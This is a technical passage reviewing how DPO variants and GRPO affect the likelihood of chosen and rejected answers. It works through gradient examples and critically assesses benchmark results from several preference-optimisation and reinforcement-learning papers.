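With $\lambda = 1$ in the gradient example, and leaving out the common factor in front of each step, each step above the floor changes the chosen answer by −1 and the rejected answer by −4. Below the floor, the changes are +3 and +1. The chosen answer therefore falls to its reference level and stays near it, with about three small falls for every rise. Over four such steps its net change is zero, while the rejected answer loses 11. The ratio of weights averages 1.25 over the cycle, which is exactly the lower limit for this pair, so the floor achieves that limit without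 anyone having to measure a gradient.

This property is attractive, but it depends on the gradients staying fixed. It also protects only the answer's total log-probability, so a crucial token could become less likely if routine words become likely enough to offset it.

Keeping the chosen answer likely does not necessarily make a model better. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO and with CPO, which has an imitation term and no reference model. The DPO model averaged 44.8 across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths, and the CPO model averaged 45.3.

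### Reweighting the two answers

Yuan and colleagues suggested a more direct remedy, which is to divide each answer's gradient by its norm before subtracting. With $\rho$ for the cosine similarity of the two gradients, the changes become

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \propto \|g_+\|\,(1-\rho), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \propto -\|g_-\|\,(1-\rho)$$

Since $\rho$ can't exceed 1, a small step on one pair never makes the chosen answer less likely or the rejected one more likely. If the two answers are very similar, their probabilities hardly change, which is reasonable for a pair like "Female" and "Female".

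Chen and colleagues turned this into an add-on for existing losses called reward calibration. It doesn't change the loss value but rescales the two gradients so that the ratio of their weights equals $\|g_-\|/\|g_+\|$. In the example, that ratio is 3/2 = 1.5, the geometric mean of the two ends of the workable range. To save time, the method estimates the norms from the output layer or the last trainable layers. It also smooths them over many steps, so it corrects the typical imbalance rather than each pair's. Training Mistral 7B took about 11.4 hours with reward calibration and 11 hours without it.

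On Pythia-2.8B, plain DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. With calibration, after a short initial phase, the probability of the chosen answer usually held steady or rose while that of the rejected answer fell, as intended. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 26.9 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the amount of smoothing. An AI judge picked the calibrated model's replies about 70% of the time.

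The results on larger models are harder to read. These are averages over six benchmarks.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, plain | Mistral 7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B, plain | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |

The gains of 12 and 20 points on Mistral are so large because they are measured against two failed runs. The plain DPO and DDRO models got identical scores on three of the six benchmarks, including 22.70% on the multiple-choice test ARC, which is roughly what guessing would give. The DDRO model also scored zero on both maths tests, as a broken model would. But the DPO model got 37.6% on the maths test GSM8K, about the same as the working models. It's hard to see how training could ruin a model's multiple-choice ability without affecting its arithmetic, so part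 of the DPO gain may come from a problem with the evaluation.

Every other Mistral run scored between 35.9 and 36.4, whichever loss it used and with or without calibration. Either these benchmarks can't distinguish the losses, or training at a very low learning rate hardly changed the model.

#### Shrinking the rejected side

DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, is simpler still. It multiplies the rejected answer's part of the DPO loss by a constant $f$ between 0 and 1:

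$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The ratio of weights is then $1/f$. In the gradient example, $f = 0.8$ gives a ratio of 1.25, so the chosen answer stays where it is and the rejected one falls by 2.2. The margin therefore widens by 2.2, compared with 3 under DPO. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general. Compared with DPO, one step leaves the chosen answer higher by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_+, g_-\rangle$, but widens the margin by less whenever the inner product is below $\|g_-\|^2$. For Llama 3 8B after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71% of the test pairs in UltraFeedback.

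A small change in $f$ made the chosen test answers much more likely. With $f = 0.95$, the trained Llama model had a perplexity of 4.5 on those answers, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so these figures correspond to probabilities of 0.22 and 0.05. The two models ranked almost the same share of test pairs correctly.

A 5% change in weight can explain this because an equal fall in both log-probabilities, which leaves the standard DPO loss unchanged, now makes the loss worse. With $f = 0.95$, a fall of 100 in both narrows the adjusted margin by 5. Values of $f$ above 1 should cause trouble, since an equal fall would then improve the loss and could go on indefinitely. When Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

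They also scored the models on MT-Bench, where an AI judge marks multi-turn conversations out of 10. Llama scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.44 with $f = 0.95$ and 6.74 with $f = 0.9$. The $f = 0.95$ setting, which restored so much probability to the chosen answers on Llama, thus did slightly worse than DPO. For Qwen 2 7B, DPO scored 6.88 and the best of sixteen DPO-Shift settings scored 7.04, but with that many settings the best one would probably look good by chance. DPO-Shift did win a direct comparison with DPO, but the judge saw a reference answer from the dataset and was told to consider how close each reply came to it, which favours a method that makes the dataset's answers more likely.

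#### Choosing which tokens to penalise

A rejected answer is rarely wrong throughout. It may set out a calculation correctly and then get one number wrong, yet DPO penalises every token. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each rejected token a weight that depends on how much penalising it would interfere with the good answer.

Before training, their program computes two inner products for each rejected token. One is with the gradient of the chosen answer in the same pair, and the other is with the average gradient of all chosen answers in the dataset. The larger of the two is the token's score $s_t$, and its weight is

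$$w_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{-s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

where the maximum runs over all tokens of the same rejected answer. The weights therefore lie between 0.27, for a token whose gradient is strongly aligned with the good answer, and 0.73, for one that strongly conflicts with it. Plain DPO corresponds to a weight of 1 everywhere.

Suppose the rejected answer in the gradient example has two tokens, whose gradients have inner products of 6 and −1 with the chosen answer's gradient. These sum to 5, as before. The weights are 0.27 and 0.54, and the chosen answer's change goes from −1 to +2.9. If both tokens had the average of those weights, the change would be +2.0. So most of the improvement in this example comes from penalising the rejected answer less overall, and the rest from penalising the first token less than the second.

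The weights look sensible on real text. One rejected answer calls the oxide OsO<sub>4</sub> strongly basic when it is acidic. The answer copied the chemical formulas correctly, and these got low weights, while the wrong labels got high ones.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs and averaged scores across 11 benchmarks. The SFT model scored 39.9, DPO 41.0, the best competing method 41.3 and GAW-PO 42.0. These figures are weak evidence for GAW-PO, since it ran with a learning rate five times DPO's.

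A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied $\beta$, which controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. The two methods behaved similarly when $\beta$ was large. DPO performed best at 0.02 and much worse below that, while GAW-PO kept improving. At 0.002, the model trained with DPO lost almost all its ability, and GAW-PO reached its highest score. The researchers also ran two controls at that setting.

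| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every token (DPO) | Near total collapse | Near total collapse |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| From the gradients (GAW-PO) | 47.8 | 75.4 |

The third row is equivalent to DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$. It avoids the collapse and beats DPO's score at the usual setting by almost five points, so most of the benefit comes from weakening the penalty rather than targeting it better. Better targeting adds another two points, more than half of which come from a single coding benchmark. That benchmark may be unusually sensitive, because one variant of GAW-PO scored only 63.0 on it.

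Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run. Dutulescu and colleagues don't report how the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers changed. Their results fit the explanation that DPO fails at low $\beta$ because it suppresses useful text, but the researchers didn't measure that suppression.

### Imitating the bad answers first

Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO. As described earlier, this weakened the squeezing effect.

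The three-token example shows why. The tokens had probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and one unit step against the third cut the second from 0.15 to 0.09, although nothing was wrong with the second token. If imitation first raises the bad token, so that the probabilities are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, the same step gives 0.71, 0.10 and 0.19. The bad token loses about half its probability, nearly all of which goes to the first token, and the second is almost unaffected. Pushing down an unlikely token mostly rearranges the probabilities of the others, because it has little probability of its own to lose.

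Training the model to imitate the rejected answer also shrinks that answer's gradient, so DPO is less likely to lower the chosen answer's probability. Both benefits fade as DPO makes the rejected answer unlikely again, so the method only postpones the problem.

Ren and Sutherland tested whether this helps by training Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two epochs of SFT followed by up to six of DPO. Two AI judges then compared the model's replies to 1,000 test questions with those of a model trained using the ordinary procedure.

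| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the model that had also imitated the rejected answers was slightly worse, as expected. After DPO, both judges rated it better, though by different margins. The comparison excluded degenerate replies, such as those that keep repeating a phrase. Ren and Sutherland found these less common with their method, so the win rates may understate its advantage.

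Ren and Sutherland point out that in many pairs both answers are reasonably good, so making both more likely in the first stage does little harm and may even help. But if the rejected answers were instructions for a crime, the first stage would train the model to write such instructions, and the second stage would have to undo that. Nobody seems to have tried this method on harmful answers.

### Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers

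Reinforcement learning penalises answers that the model has just written, so it rarely penalises answers that the model was unlikely to give. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and for maths a program checks the results. Each answer's weight is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore penalises each wrong answer most heavily on questions that the model usually gets right.

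#### Correct answers that barely gain

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested whether GRPO makes correct answers more likely. They took small Qwen and DeepSeek models, applied a single update for one question, measured the change in the correct answers' average log-probability, and reset the model before the next question. Many correct answers gained very little, and some became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalty on wrong answers, the gains were often several times as large. For some questions, though, the correct answers gained more with the penalty.

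The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right. One was correctly reasoned until a late mistake, and another gave the right result in the wrong format. This is the same overlap problem as in DPO, except that the model sampled these answers itself.

Removing the penalty altogether did not produce a better model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five maths benchmarks before either kind of training, 41.1% after GRPO and 39.8% after training on correct answers only. The difference between the two methods is small, and half of it comes from one more correct answer on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Still, training on correct answers only did not solve the most problems, even though it raised the log-probabilities of correct answers the most.

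Deng and colleagues then removed or reduced the penalty only for those tokens in wrong answers whose hidden embeddings in the model resemble those of tokens in correct answers. This raised the likelihood of the correct answers more than GRPO did. It also raised the average score from 41.1% to 41.9% on the same model and from 33.9% to 36.3% on Qwen2.5-3B.

#### Collapse in search agents

A slow loss of probability can also destroy a training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. GRPO training of these models often fails suddenly.

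In the run they describe, the log-probability of correct answers at first stayed flat, then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120. Rewards rose throughout this period, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong. After about step 120, the log-probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded, and the model began to write random tokens.

The likely cause is that a wrong final answer often follows a good search. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of failed attempts retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO penalised those queries along with the later mistakes. Retrieved text adds to the problem because the model didn't write it and gives lower probabilities to whatever it writes next. Unlikely tokens have large gradients, so each fall in likelihood makes later penalties more disruptive.

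The remedy is an added penalty, similar to DPOP's floor, on any update that makes a query or reply from a successful attempt less likely than it was just before the update. The penalty applies only to the tokens that lost probability. With enough weight on it, the runs no longer collapsed. The average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 0.35 to 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.40 to 0.48 for its instruction-tuned version. The scores of 0.35 and 0.40 are from an earlier paper's best checkpoints before collapse, so part of the gain comes from being able to train for longer.

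This is fairly good evidence that falling likelihood contributes to the collapse, because preventing the fall also prevented the collapse. However, a term that resists falls in likelihood also slows the model's drift in general, which might stabilise training even if the collapse had another cause.

#### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a model trained only on penalties can do very well, which is unexpected given the results above. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 maths problems, using only the correct samples in one version and only the wrong ones in another. They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right.

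Training on wrong answers alone improved both models over almost the whole range of $k$, the number of attempts per problem, and often matched PPO and GRPO. After this training, Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning mode switched off solved 94.0% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO. Training on correct answers alone didn't improve that model at all. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success rate for single attempts, but with more than 8 attempts the model did worse than before training, because it had become very good at repeating a few solutions and had lost others.

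Zhu and colleagues explain this with the same equation that produces the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland conclude from it that the lost probability goes to the most likely token, while Zhu and colleagues conclude that it goes to other plausible answers. Both are right, because the result depends on which token is penalised. The probability goes to the most likely token when an unlikely one is penalised, and to the plausible alternatives when the most likely token is itself penalised.

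When the model samples its own answers, the second case is the usual one. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 appears in about one sample in 100,000, so training hardly ever penalises it. On average, the penalty fades as the token becomes rare, much as it does in unlikelihood training. With an off-policy dataset, the penalty doesn't fade in this way, because the same unlikely answer appears in every epoch.

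Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the search agents also trained on their own samples. Repeatedly penalising likely tokens can flatten the distribution, and the search agents' output grew more varied until it was nonsense. In the maths experiments, the model's predictions stayed about as varied as before training, which kept alternative solutions available. One difference is that the search agents read retrieved text, which keeps putting them in contexts where they are unsure. Another is that Zhu and colleagues used models that were already good at maths, so the next most likely answer was often correct.

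The studies also differ in that Deng and colleagues measured the probability of particular correct solutions after one update, while Zhu and colleagues counted solved problems after a full run. A model can solve more problems even as a particular correct solution becomes less likely, if the lost probability moves to other correct solutions. Both studies support penalising wrong answers, because leaving those answers out of training led to a worse model.

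The maths experiments also differ from the earlier failure with refusals in that a program checked the results, so training penalised only wrong answers. The refusal data were on-policy too, but most pairs contained two refusals, so DPO penalised a good answer for being slightly worse than another.

### When a less likely good answer matters

A fall in the chosen answers' probability often does no harm to general helpfulness. In Yang and colleagues' MT-Bench test, ordinary DPO raised Llama 3 8B's score from 5.64 to 6.51 and Qwen 2 7B's from 5.88 to 6.88, even though it made the chosen answers less likely on average. A question about cooking or travel has thousands of good replies, so it matters little if the one in the dataset becomes less likely. The fall matters more when there are few good answers, or when the most likely replacement is dangerous.

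Penalties can also train the model in situations that imitation can't, such as after it has sampled "yes" in the Great Wall example. But penalising "yes, it is the only human structure visible from there" only makes that continuation less likely, and the model's existing probabilities determine what replaces it. If the next most likely continuation is another false claim about the Great Wall, the penalty replaces one bad answer with another, and the developer needs either more penalties or an example of how to recover from a wrong start.
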